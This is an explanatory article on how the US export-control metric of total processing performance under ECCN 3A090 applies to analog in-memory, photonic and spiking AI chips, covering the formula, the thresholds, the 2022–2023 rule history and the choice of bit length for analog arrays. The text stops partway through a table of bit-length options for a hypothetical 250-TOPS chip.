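# How export-control performance metrics apply to analog, photonic and spiking AI chips

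## What the rules measure and what non-digital chips do

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civil goods and goods with both civil and military uses. Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to restrict sales of chips for training and running large AI models, chiefly to keep them from companies based in China.

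Whether a chip falls under these restrictions depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its rate of arithmetic multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An ordinary digital chip's datasheet gives both numbers, so its TPP is easy to calculate. Analog chips, however, compute with voltages and currents, photonic chips with light, and spiking chips with brief pulses. These chips may have no clear bit length or perform no countable multiplications, but their exporters still have to work out whether they need a licence.

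### How a control list works

BIS lists the commodities, software and technology it restricts in *The Commerce Control List*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the one for advanced computing chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods, and the remaining digits identify the entry.

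An entry describes an item by technical parameters and gives one or more reasons for controlling it. A table then shows which destinations each reason applies to. For example, a shotgun with a barrel shorter than 18 inches falls under national-security and regional-stability controls. A longer barrel removes those two controls but leaves the gun under crime-control rules. The exporter measures the barrel, finds the reasons that apply, and looks up the destination country to see whether the sale needs a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry, such as BB guns and paintball guns, are designated EAR99. They usually ship without a licence, though the buyer or the intended use can still make one necessary.

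ECCN 3A090 works the same way, but with arithmetic instead of barrel length. The destinations it covers have changed several times. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for the most powerful chips anywhere in the world, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters instead need a licence for countries in the EAR's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on, with an exclusion for recipients that have a US headquarters or a US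 parent. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the summary at the head of the rule lists only the other five.

Chips that require a licence can still be exported if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the application. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export advanced chips to China or Macau with a presumption of denial. It then began reviewing some exports from the United States case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, case-by-case review is available for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided that the applicant supplies certifications and data. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors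 Exported to China* (2026) gives the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. TPP therefore helps determine both whether a chip is on the control list and how BIS reviews an application to export it.

### The arithmetic behind TPP

Neural networks, the mathematical structures behind current AI models, consist mostly of weighted sums. A unit in the network receives several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, and adds up the products. With inputs of 2, 5 and 1 and weights of 3, 1 and 4, the weighted sum is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. A computer can calculate this by repeating one step, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total (D = A × B + C). This example takes three MACs, and a large model needs trillions.

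The definition of TPP starts from this step. The text of ECCN 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because, by industry convention, one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. This product therefore often matches the figure that manufacturers print on datasheets as TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or, for floating-point numbers, as teraFLOPS.

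The bit length of the operation is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two inputs to the multiplication. A unit that multiplies 8-bit values by 4-bit weights has a bit length of 8. The width of the running total does not affect the bit length, although designers usually make the total wider than the inputs so that large sums fit.

BIS gives a worked example. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers has a MacTOPS of 300, and 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit floating-point numbers has a MacTOPS of 150, and 2 × 150 × 16 is also 4,800. Multiplying by the bit length makes the two rates comparable. Many digital chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so without that factor a chip would look twice as powerful if its maker quoted the rate for the shorter format.

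Several further instructions close off ways of arriving at a low figure:

- The rate is the theoretical maximum, and BIS assumes it to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims for the chip in its published material. Slower performance in real use does not reduce it.
- If a chip handles several bit lengths, the one that yields the highest TPP counts.
- If a chip can skip multiplications by zero, which makers call sparsity, the exporter uses the rate without skipping.
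- The exporter adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip.

Adding the TPP of a chip's units can matter. Suppose a chip has a large unit that performs 500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and a smaller one that performs 50 trillion at 16 bits. The large unit has a TPP of 4,000 and the smaller one adds 800, bringing the chip to 4,800.

### The thresholds in ECCN 3A090

The thresholds took their present form in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an older paragraph containing four subparagraphs with two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b. Both use TPP and performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting only dies with non-planar transistors, which more advanced manufacturing processes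 use.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is covered if it meets any one row. The density thresholds apply to chips with moderate total performance on a small die area, because a buyer could use more of them. For example, a hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an applicable die area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6.0 and falls under 3A090.a.2. If the area is 750 square millimetres, the density is 4.0 and the chip meets both b.1 and b.2. At 1,500 square millimetres, the density is 2.0 and the chip meets only b.1. At 2,000 square millimetres, the density is 1.5 and the chip meets no row.

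The rules also depend on whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres. A chip that was neither falls outside both paragraphs if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or above, it remains on the list but may qualify for a licence exception, which lets an exporter ship without an individual licence under certain conditions. In the 2025 text, the same exception is open to data-centre chips under 3A090.b but not to those under 3A090.a. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory and uses a measure unrelated to TPP.

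The November 2026 rule changed the destinations and the duties of chip manufacturers. Its summary mentions no change to the TPP and density figures.

### Four ways to compute a weighted sum

**Digital chips** represent every number as a pattern of bits, each either 0 or 1. To compute the sum above, a digital chip fetches 2 and 3 from memory, sends them through logic gates that produce the bits of 6, and adds the result to a running total. It then does the same with 5 and 1, and with 1 and 4. An AI chip contains many thousands of these multiply-accumulate circuits, all working in step with a clock. A hypothetical chip with 100,000 circuits, each completing one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle at 1.5 billion cycles a second, has a peak rate of 150 MacTOPS. If the inputs are 16 bits wide, its TPP is 4,800. An engineer can identify what each term of the formula refers to in the chip's design.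 Much of the energy in such a chip goes into moving weights between memory and arithmetic circuits, which is a large part of why designers look for alternatives.

**Analog in-memory chips** do arithmetic inside the memory array that stores the weights, so the weights don't have to move. In a common design, the memory is a grid of wires with a cell at each crossing, and each cell stores a weight as its conductance (how readily it lets current through). The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, so voltages of 2, 5 and 1 across conductances of 3, 1 and 4 give currents of 6, 5 and 4 in suitable units. These currents flow into a shared column wire, where they add up to 15. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns does the equivalent of 65,536 multiply-accumulates in a single reading.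 Other designs hold the values as electric charge on small capacitors. Conductance and charge are continuous quantities, so the values in the array have no width in bits, and noise and small differences between cells make the result approximate.

**Photonic matrix multipliers** do the same with light. Modulators set the brightness of several beams according to the inputs, and the beams pass through an optical circuit whose settings hold the weights. In one design, each beam crosses an element that lets through a fixed fraction of the light. A passive element can only dim a beam, so the chip scales the weights 3, 1 and 4 down to 0.75, 0.25 and 1. Beams of brightness 2, 5 and 1 then emerge at 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A detector that receives all three registers 3.75, and the electronics multiply by four to recover 15. Other designs send the beams through a mesh of interferometers, which split light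 and recombine it so that the waves reinforce or cancel one another. The settings of the mesh determine the whole matrix of weights. Light crosses the circuit in a tiny fraction of a microsecond, but the number of results per second depends more on the modulators, the detectors and the electronics around them.

**Spiking processors** are modeled on nerve cells. Each unit holds a running value that changes mainly when a brief event, called a spike, arrives from another unit over a weighted connection. The processor then adds the connection's weight to the running value, an update called a synaptic operation. When the value passes a threshold, the unit sends out a spike and resets. The inputs 2, 5 and 1 can be encoded as numbers of spikes. Two spikes cross the connection of weight 3, five cross the one of weight 1 and one crosses the one of weight 4, so the running value climbs to 3 + 3 + 1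 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 15. This takes eight additions and no multiplication, where a digital chip needed three multiply-accumulates. An input of zero sends no spikes and requires almost no work, so the amount of work depends on the data. Many spiking processors consist entirely of ordinary digital circuits, while others use an analog voltage as the running value. The TPP formula is hard to apply to spiking processors because their work is counted in synaptic operations, not because of how they represent numbers.

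### Converters and hybrid chips

Almost all accelerators that compute with currents or light receive data from digital memory and send results to digital networks, so they have to convert signals in both directions. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns the bits of each input into a voltage or drives a modulator. After the weighted sum, an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures the current or the light detector's signal and rounds it to one of a fixed number of levels, which is 256 for an 8-bit ADC.

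Digital logic also handles work that analog circuits do badly. A layer of a neural network is often larger than a single array, so the chip divides it among several arrays and adds their partial results digitally. Between layers, the network applies other functions, such as setting every negative number to zero, which are also usually easier in digital form. Converting back to bits after each layer also prevents the noise of one analog step from passing into the next and growing there. But the converters take up area and use energy, often enough to cancel much of what the analog computation saved, so designers keep the converters' resolution low.

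This mixture is the main difficulty in export classification. Suppose a data-centre chip's digital logic performs 20 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, while its analog arrays do the equivalent of 1,000 trillion. The digital logic alone has a TPP of 160, a tenth of the lowest threshold in the table. If the analog arrays also count, at 8 bits, they add 8,000, for a total of 8,160, far above the 4,800 threshold of 3A090.a.1. If the inputs count as 4 bits because the DACs accept no more than that, the total is 4,160, and the classification depends on performance density. An exporter has to justify the chosen figure from the wording of the entry.

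### The order of questions

The first step in classifying such a chip is to check whether it is in scope. Paragraphs .a and .b cover "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units", so a chip without such a unit is outside them however fast it computes. Scope is harder to determine for most accelerators because they are hybrids, and a hybrid chip can contain digital logic that contributes little to its arithmetic.

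To apply the metric to a chip that is within scope, the classifier has to find a rate of multiply-accumulates and a bit length, add up the processing units, divide by the applicable die area and compare the results with the table. The classifier also has to establish whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

A chip that 3A090 does not cover may still fall under an older Commerce Control List entry for computers or components. Some of these entries date from a time when optical and neural computers were a separate concern. If no entry on the list fits, the chip is EAR99. A chip's classification also affects the products that contain it, so a server with a 3A090 chip belongs in a related entry, such as ECCN 4A090 for computers.

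The remaining considerations are what the chip is for (its end use) and who receives it (its end user), and the destination country alone does not determine either. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained that a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence for advanced computing items even if the company is located elsewhere. BIS interprets exports "for" such a company broadly. Holland & Knight report that the preamble to the November 2026 rule includes cases where the company buys the chips directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The same rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million of aggregate TPP, the summed TPP of the chips whose power they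 use. A total of 12 million is equivalent to 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800 each.

These headquarters and data-centre controls apply to chips in 3A090 and products in the related entries, so a photonic or analog chip judged to be outside 3A090 is also outside these controls. Other end-use and end-user controls in the EAR apply regardless of an item's performance, so an unlisted chip can still need a licence if, for example, the buyer is on a US government list of restricted parties.

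## Does the chip contain a "digital processing unit"?

Paragraphs .a and .b of ECCN 3A090 apply only to chips with "digital processing units", which the entry does not define. The definition hardly matters for a graphics processor, because all of its arithmetic is digital, but it can determine whether an exporter needs a licence for a chip that does most of its arithmetic with electric currents or light. BIS introduced the phrase in October 2023. Before that, 3A090 covered analog hardware by name, and several arguments about the current wording depend on the older text.

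### The analog clause of October 2022

When the Bureau of Industry and Security created ECCN 3A090 in October 2022, it limited the entry to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Such a chip was on the list if it also scored 4,800 or more in any one of four calculations:

- Under a.1, the exporter took the digital processor units that execute machine instructions, multiplied their rate in TOPS by the bit length of each operation, and added up the results.
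- Under a.2, the exporter did the same for other digital "primitive computational units", for example a bank of multipliers outside any programmable processor.
- Under a.3, the exporter took the TOPS of all "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units and multiplied the total by 8. Multi-value and multi-level units work with several distinct levels instead of only 0 and 1.
- Under a.4, the exporter added together the results of the other three calculations.

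Paragraph a.3 is the 2022 clause on analog chips. It always used a multiplier of 8, so nobody had to decide how many bits an analog current represented. An analog chip reached the threshold at 600 TOPS (600 × 8 = 4,800), the same rate as a digital chip working on 8-bit integers.

In 2022, the hypothetical hybrid chip with 1,000 analog TOPS and 20 digital TOPS at 8 bits would have scored 8,160 under a.4, whatever the resolution of its data converters. Paragraph a.4 also covered chips whose analog and digital parts reached the threshold of 4,800 only when added together. For example, a chip with 300 analog TOPS (2,400) and 150 digital TOPS at 16 bits (2,400) would have scored exactly 4,800.

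BIS defined a primitive computational unit broadly, as something that receives one or more inputs and produces one or more outputs, with or without adjustable weights. The signals could be analog levels or digital values. BIS's examples included analog multipliers, spiking units, and units that use photonics or memristors (resistors that retain a programmed resistance).

The weak point was how BIS counted operations. It credited a primitive computational unit with 2N − 1 operations each time the unit updated an output from N inputs. The weighted sum of 2, 5 and 1 with weights 3, 1 and 4 takes three multiplications and two additions, and the formula correctly gives five operations if N is 3. But BIS also counted each adjustable weight as an input, which makes N equal to 6 and the total 11. A datasheet would list six operations, two for each multiply-accumulate.

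In an array column with 256 inputs and 256 weights, the literal rule gives 1,023 operations and the datasheet convention gives 512. A hypothetical analog chip advertised at 400 TOPS would therefore have scored 3,200 by its datasheet, below the threshold, and about 6,400 by the literal rule, above it. BIS told exporters to assume the highest rate that the manufacturer claimed, which suggested using the datasheet figure, but the technical notes did not reconcile the two methods.

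Digital chips had a similar problem with bit length, which BIS defined in 2022 as the highest bit length of any input or output of the operation. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit values may add the products into a 32-bit total. If that total counted as the output, a chip reached 4,800 at 150 TOPS, whereas in BIS's own example a chip needed 600 TOPS at 8 bits.

### The rewrite of October 2023

BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. Several comments concerned the arithmetic. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another asked for a formula, and a third thought the reference to bit-manipulation operations could cover almost any kind of data processing.

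In its reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practitioner's guide with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, but decided to change the text instead. It replaced paragraphs a.1 to a.4 with new paragraphs .a and .b for chips with "one or more digital processing units". The TPP formula replaced the old calculations, and the Bureau removed the rule of 2N − 1 operations, the list of photonic, memristor and spiking units, and the fixed multiplier of 8 for analog hardware.

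BIS said the rewrite was meant to make the calculation simpler and more objective. It gave no reason for dropping the analog clause, either in its replies to comments or in its account of the changes to 3A090. None of the 78 topics concerns analog, photonic or spiking chips, although BIS had asked in 2022 whether a broader or different scope would be better.

BIS may have removed the analog clause only as a side effect of changing its metric. Once it had replaced "operations" with multiply-accumulates, it no longer needed the old counting rules and could have deleted the analog clause along with them. BIS wrote that the new paragraphs expanded the control, and it added performance density to prevent "technical workarounds". Deliberately releasing analog chips from the control would have fit poorly with those aims.

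On the other hand, BIS could have written "processing units" without the word "digital". The 2022 text listed both digital and analog units, and a lawyer would normally infer that an agency that keeps only one of two listed categories means to drop the other. But the new phrase also closely resembles the opening of the old a.1, "One or more digital processor units", so the drafters may simply have adapted the paragraph that covered ordinary chips.

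The preamble is an imprecise guide to the new text. In one reply, BIS wrote that it was retaining the 2022 transfer-rate test, but the revised entry does not contain that test. The preamble's omission of analog chips is therefore weak evidence of any particular intention by BIS.

The phrase "digital processing unit" was still in both paragraphs of 3A090 when the Bureau of Industry and Security republished the entry in February 2025. The bureau's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to the phrase, and Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight do not list one among the rule's main changes. But the rule amends the part of the regulations that contains the control list, so an exporter should check the entry's current wording before relying on an argument about the word "digital".

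### What could be a digital processing unit

The provisions that BIS deleted help somewhat to clarify the term. A digital processor unit under a.1 executed machine instructions. If "digital processing unit" meant the same today, the entry would not cover an accelerator made of fixed digital multipliers, however powerful. That seems unlikely, because TPP measures multiply-accumulates. The phrase probably also covers the digital circuits that used to fall under a.2.

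A typical hybrid chip has several parts that might count as a digital processing unit. A small general-purpose processor core that manages the rest of the chip is one in any ordinary sense. Digital circuits that add partial results from several arrays or apply a function between layers probably count too, because they calculate new digital values from digital inputs. A data converter is more doubtful, because either its input or its output is digital, but not both, and it changes the form of a value without calculating a new one. Timing logic that opens and closes switches around an analog array is also hard to classify.

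An exporter might define "processing unit" much more narrowly, arguing that a circuit unable to multiply and accumulate is not one because a unit's TPP depends on its rate of multiply-accumulates. A chip whose digital logic only adds and compares numbers would then be outside 3A090. But the formula works equally well if that circuit is a processing unit with a TPP of zero, and the entry sets no minimum TPP for counting as a processing unit.

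This question is easier to answer for spiking processors. A spiking processor made entirely of digital circuits has digital processing units in the ordinary sense, regardless of its TPP.

Chips with no digital processing unit are probably rare, because hybrid designs rely on digital logic for much of their work. The most likely example is a bare analog array or photonic core that a company sells separately from the digital chip that controls it. BIS explained in 2023 that 3A090 controls items by the performance of a single chip, so the exporter would classify the two parts separately and would not add their TPPs together.

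Putting both parts in one package would probably change the answer, because the digital die would bring the whole integrated circuit into scope. A single integrated circuit can apparently contain more than one die, since the exporter calculates performance density using the combined area of all the qualifying logic dies.

### Which units count on a hybrid chip

If a chip contains at least one digital processing unit, the exporter has to decide whether the chip's analog units count towards TPP. On a digital-only reading, the exporter compares only the digital units' total with the thresholds. On a whole-chip reading, one digital unit puts the chip in scope, and every processing unit then counts. A chip with no digital unit is outside both paragraphs on either reading.

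The table applies these readings to three hypothetical chips, each with 1,000 analog TOPS. All figures assume 8-bit operations, and the 2022 column also assumes that each chip met the transfer-rate test.

| Digital part of the chip | 2022 total | Digital-only TPP | Whole-chip TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TOPS | 8,160 | 160 | 8,160 |
| 600 TOPS | 12,800 | 4,800 | 12,800 |
| No digital processing unit | 8,000 | Out of scope | Out of scope |

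The second chip is on the list either way, but the first is on it only under the whole-chip reading.

The digital-only reading starts from the grammar of paragraph .a, which covers "Integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units having either of the following" and then lists the TPP and density thresholds. The second "having" comes directly after "digital processing units", so the thresholds seem to describe those units. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) paraphrases the text this way, referring to digital processing units "that have" the specified TPP. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily similarly described the 2023 paragraphs as covering chips with at least one digital processing unit "that has" it. Neither paraphrase deals with hybrid chips, so they are only modest support.

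The digital-only reading is more workable if the thresholds apply to all the digital units together. Read strictly, the second paraphrase would require a single unit to reach the threshold alone, which cannot be right because exporters must add up the units, and a large digital chip may contain thousands of them.

The deletion of a.4 also supports this reading. In 2022, a.4 expressly provided for adding analog and digital results. BIS did not replace it with another provision that mentions analog units.

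Several parts of the entry point towards the whole-chip reading. BIS defines TPP as a figure "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital", and the steps that follow again include each processing unit on the chip. In Note 2, BIS treats TPP as a property of the chip by referring to items that do or do not have a TPP of 4,800. It treats performance density the same way, since the denominator includes logic dies whether or not they hold digital processing units.

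In 2022, a year before it wrote the TPP formula, BIS published a list of primitive computational units that included "Processing units using photonics or non-linear optics" and "Processing units using analog or multi-level nonvolatile weights". BIS was therefore using "processing units" for analog and photonic hardware as well as digital. If the term kept that meaning, "all processing units" in the TPP formula includes the analog arrays on a hybrid chip.

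The same history supports excluding chips with no digital unit. If "processing units" already covered every kind of hardware, the word "digital" in the opening line must narrow that term, because otherwise the word would add nothing.

On balance, the text favours the whole-chip reading, which follows BIS's instructions for calculating TPP more closely and suits a rule meant to expand the control and prevent workarounds. However, it isn't clear that BIS intended the results of either reading. Under the whole-chip reading, adding a tiny processor core to an analog array that would otherwise be outside the entry could make thousands of analog TOPS count. The digital-only reading avoids this problem, but it leaves a powerful AI chip outside 3A090 as long as its digital part is small.

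A chip that is outside 3A090 on either ground may still fall under ECCN 3A991.p, which BIS added to the control list in October 2022. Its original text covers integrated circuits not specified elsewhere with a processing performance of 8 TOPS or more, and it does not require a digital unit. The control is for anti-terrorism reasons and affects far fewer destinations than 3A090 does. The only change to 3A991.p that BIS described in the 2023 rewrite was a conforming change to one of its technical notes.

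### In-memory and neural processors in Note 3

In Note 3, BIS lists types of chip that 3A090 includes, among them graphics processors, "neural processors" and "in-memory processors". The mention of in-memory processors fits poorly with the digital-only reading. In an analog in-memory chip, the array does nearly all the multiply-accumulates, so the digital logic alone would rarely reach a threshold. Under the whole-chip reading, the term would cover more chips because the arrays would count.

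But in-memory processors can also be digital, with logic gates placed among or beside the memory cells. Those chips have digital processing units and calculable bit lengths, and they fit Note 3 on any reading. The term "neural processor" is an even weaker sign that a chip isn't digital, since many neural processors are ordinary digital accelerators designed for neural networks.

A chip is not controlled merely because its type is listed in Note 3. A small graphics processor with a TPP of 500 is a listed type but meets none of the thresholds. Likewise, an in-memory processor must still satisfy the opening words of the paragraph, including the requirement for a digital processing unit. Note 3 is therefore a poor basis for claiming that 3A090 covers a purely analog chip.

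The note is also weaker evidence because the same types of chip already appeared in the October 2022 version, when the analog clause was in force and analog in-memory processors plainly belonged on the list. BIS may have kept the words because it still meant to cover those chips, or it may have carried the list over without reconsidering each item. The 2025 text shows some sign of loose drafting. In Note 4, BIS refers to chips excluded under "Note 2 or 3", although Note 3 does not exclude anything.

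On balance, Note 3 slightly supports counting the analog arrays of a hybrid chip, but it gives little support for applying the metric to a chip with no digital unit.

### Chips not meant for data centres

Exporters of many smaller chips don't have to choose between these readings, because Note 2 excludes chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. BIS added the exclusion in 2023 to keep its new, lower thresholds from covering more and more chips for other markets over time. It also asked for comments on how to refine the exclusion to cover other chips unlikely to be used for training large AI systems.

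A chip can benefit from Note 2 only if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A chip designed for cameras loses the benefit if its maker also markets it for servers, and a chip designed for servers doesn't qualify even if its maker advertises it for another use.

Suppose a camera chip has analog arrays rated at 400 TOPS and digital logic rated at 10 TOPS. At 8 bits, its TPP is 80 on the digital-only reading and 3,280 on the whole-chip reading. If the maker has neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, it is outside 3A090 on either reading. If the maker starts marketing it for servers, Note 2 no longer applies. With an applicable die area of 500 square millimetres, the chip has a performance density of 6.56 on the whole-chip reading and meets 3A090.a.2. It still meets no threshold on the digital-only reading, so the exporter now has to determine which reading is correct.

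The exporter can therefore start by calculating the highest defensible total, counting every unit and using the longest bit length anyone could reasonably assign to the analog inputs. If that total is below 1,600, the chip meets no row of either paragraph, even if it is meant for data centres. If the total is between 1,600 and 4,800, Note 2 may exclude the chip. The meaning of "digital processing unit" matters mainly for data-centre chips above 1,600 and for any chip at 4,800 or above.

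Under Note 4, a chip that Note 2 excludes from 3A090 does not bring a computer containing it into ECCN 4A090, or other equipment containing it into the related paragraphs ending in .z. For a company that sells finished devices, this can matter more than the chip's own classification.

### Asking BIS

Exporters can classify most items themselves, but they can also ask BIS for a decision. In a commodity classification request, the exporter describes a particular item and asks which ECCN applies. In an advisory opinion, BIS interprets the regulations, and the question doesn't have to be about classifying one product. In the 2023 rule, for example, BIS told exporters to request an advisory opinion if they were unsure whether a company counted as a party to a transaction.

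For a finished hybrid chip, a classification request is the more direct route. A company still designing its product might ask for an opinion on whether analog arrays are "processing units" for TPP. The answer could affect whether the company puts a processor core on the same chip as the arrays.

A classification decision can also be useful when the exporter already accepts that the chip is on the list. In 2023 BIS created the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception, which requires exporters of certain chips to Macau or countries in group D:5 to notify BIS first and wait for a 25-day review. BIS does not require a classification decision with the notification, but it advised that one would help limit concerns about the item's technical nature. An unusual chip is likely to raise more of these concerns than a graphics processor.

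BIS's 2023 replies to comments give a little evidence of how it approaches such questions. A commenter asked about components for routers and switches whose performance reached the 3A090 thresholds. BIS answered that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment and that it would not classify a router or switch as a computer. It considered the type of equipment and the purpose of the control as well as the performance figure. The same approach could lead BIS to apply the control to an analog chip built to train large AI models, because it wrote the control to cover chips useful for that purpose.

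A useful request for a hybrid chip would identify every digital unit, including any processor core not involved in the neural-network arithmetic. It would give the multiply-accumulate rate and input width of each digital and analog unit, the area and manufacturing process of each die, and the markets the maker names in its published material. It should also show the TPP with and without the analog arrays. If the exporter supplies only the digital total, BIS might answer without considering the arrays, leaving the main uncertainty about the chip unresolved.

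## Calculating TPP for analog in-memory chips

If the analog arrays of a hybrid chip count towards its TPP, the exporter needs a rate of multiply-accumulates and a bit length for them. The rate is usually easy to find, because makers of analog chips, like makers of digital chips, advertise TOPS. The bit length is harder to determine, because an input in an analog array is a voltage or a pulse, a weight is a conductance or a charge, and several figures in the chip's specification could be taken as the bit length. The same chip can fall above or below a threshold depending on which figure the exporter picks.

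### From stored weights to a digital result

*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes an IBM chip that performs all the usual steps. Each of its 64 cores has a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so the chip holds about 4.2 million weights. The cells use phase-change memory, whose conductance depends on how much of the material is crystalline.

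The chip first stores each weight as a conductance. A conductance can't be negative, so each cell has two memory devices for positive weights and two for negative ones. To write a weight, the chip sends a pulse of current through a device, reads the resulting conductance and adjusts the next pulse according to the error. It repeats this up to 30 times, stopping once the conductance is within 5 units of the target. That tolerance is about 6% of the largest weight if one device holds it (80 units) and about 3% if two devices share it (160 units).

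The chip turns each 8-bit input into a fixed-voltage pulse whose duration depends on the number. A longer pulse lets proportionally more charge through a cell. Pulses lasting 2, 5 and 1 nanoseconds through cells with conductances of 3, 1 and 4 therefore deliver charges of 6, 5 and 4 in suitable units, which add up to 15 on the shared wire.

At the end of the wire, an ADC measures the current over a set time and outputs two 12-bit numbers, one for the positive current and one for the negative. Digital logic next to the array converts these to 16-bit floating-point numbers, corrects them for known ADC errors, applies the network's activation function and rounds the result to 8 bits for the next core. A single weighted sum thus passes through circuits that are 8, 12, 16 and 8 bits wide, and the weights have no definite bit width.

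Other chips add charge on capacitors instead of current through memory devices. Suppose three equal capacitors hold voltages of 6, 5 and 4, each representing one product. When switches connect them, the charge spreads evenly and all three settle at the average, 5. Multiplying by the number of capacitors gives their sum, 15. EnCharge AI (2025), a start-up that makes such chips, contrasts this method with adding currents through transistors, which it says vary between cells and respond nonlinearly. IEEE Spectrum reported that summing charge could overcome the noise that has held back other analog AI chips.

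### Noise, drift and converter resolution

To measure their chip's error, Le Gallo and colleagues programmed a random matrix of weights into each core, sent in 2,048 random input vectors and compared the outputs with a high-precision calculation. They then separated the error caused by wrongly stored weights from the error caused by other sources, such as noise during reading, current leakage and imperfect converters. With one device per weight, wrongly stored weights caused nearly all of the error. Using two devices per weight reduced that error enough for the other sources to become noticeable.

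Their summary helps with the bit-length question. They compared the IBM chip with a hypothetical digital chip that had 8-bit inputs and outputs and weights of adjustable width. With one device per weight, the IBM chip was about as precise as the digital chip with 3-bit weights. With two devices per weight, its precision was between what the digital chip would have with 3-bit and 4-bit weights.

Precision also changes with time. The conductance of a phase-change device drifts downwards after programming, according to

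G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

where G(t₀) is the conductance at an initial time t₀ and ν is a small number that differs from device to device. Take two hypothetical devices with ν equal to 0.05 and 0.04. When the time since programming has grown a thousandfold, the first retains 71% of its initial conductance and the second 76%. The chip can scale up all its results to make up for the average loss, but each device is then still about 3.5% off in opposite directions. The IBM chip's total error accordingly grew over time even with this kind of correction.

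The output converter also limits precision. The exact sum of 256 products of unsigned 8-bit numbers can require 24 bits, but a 12-bit converter distinguishes only 4,096 levels. A converter with more bits would preserve more of the sum, but beyond a certain point the extra bits would mostly record noise.

### The effective number of bits

Engineers often express all of these errors as an effective number of bits, which is the width of an ideal converter that would produce the same amount of error. The usual formula for data converters is

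effective bits = (SNR − 1.76) / 6.02

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, with distortion normally included in the noise. Each additional bit halves the rounding error, and halving an error improves the ratio by 6.02 decibels. The 1.76 comes from the convention of testing converters with a sine wave. A chip with a ratio of 37.9 decibels, where the signal is about 78 times as large as the noise, has 6 effective bits.

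*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead defines precision as the base-2 logarithm of the size of the correct result divided by the size of the error. In one of the paper's tests, the error averaged 18.6% of the result, or 2.4 bits of precision. The same error corresponds to 14.6 decibels, for which the converter formula gives 2.1 bits.

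The result also depends on the task. Zuo and colleagues' circuit solves matrix equations, some of which magnify small errors much more than others. It delivered about 2.4 bits on one matrix and 4 or 5 bits on a less sensitive one. Because of drift, the result also depends on the chip's age. An exporter who wanted to use effective bits for TPP would therefore have to specify the formula, the test problem and the time since programming, none of which BIS's text covers.

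### Choosing a bit length for a 250-TOPS chip

The maker of a hypothetical data-centre chip rates it at 250 TOPS, or 125 MacTOPS. The chip's inputs and weights are nominally 8 bits wide, its output converters have 10 bits, and noise reduces the precision of its results to 6 effective bits. For simplicity, this example assumes that the chip's digital logic adds nothing to the total.

| Candidate for the bit length | Bits | TPP |
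|---|---|---|
| Nominal width of the inputs | 8 | 2,000 |
| Nominal width of the weights | 8 | 2,000 |
| Resolution of the output converter | 10 | 2,500 |
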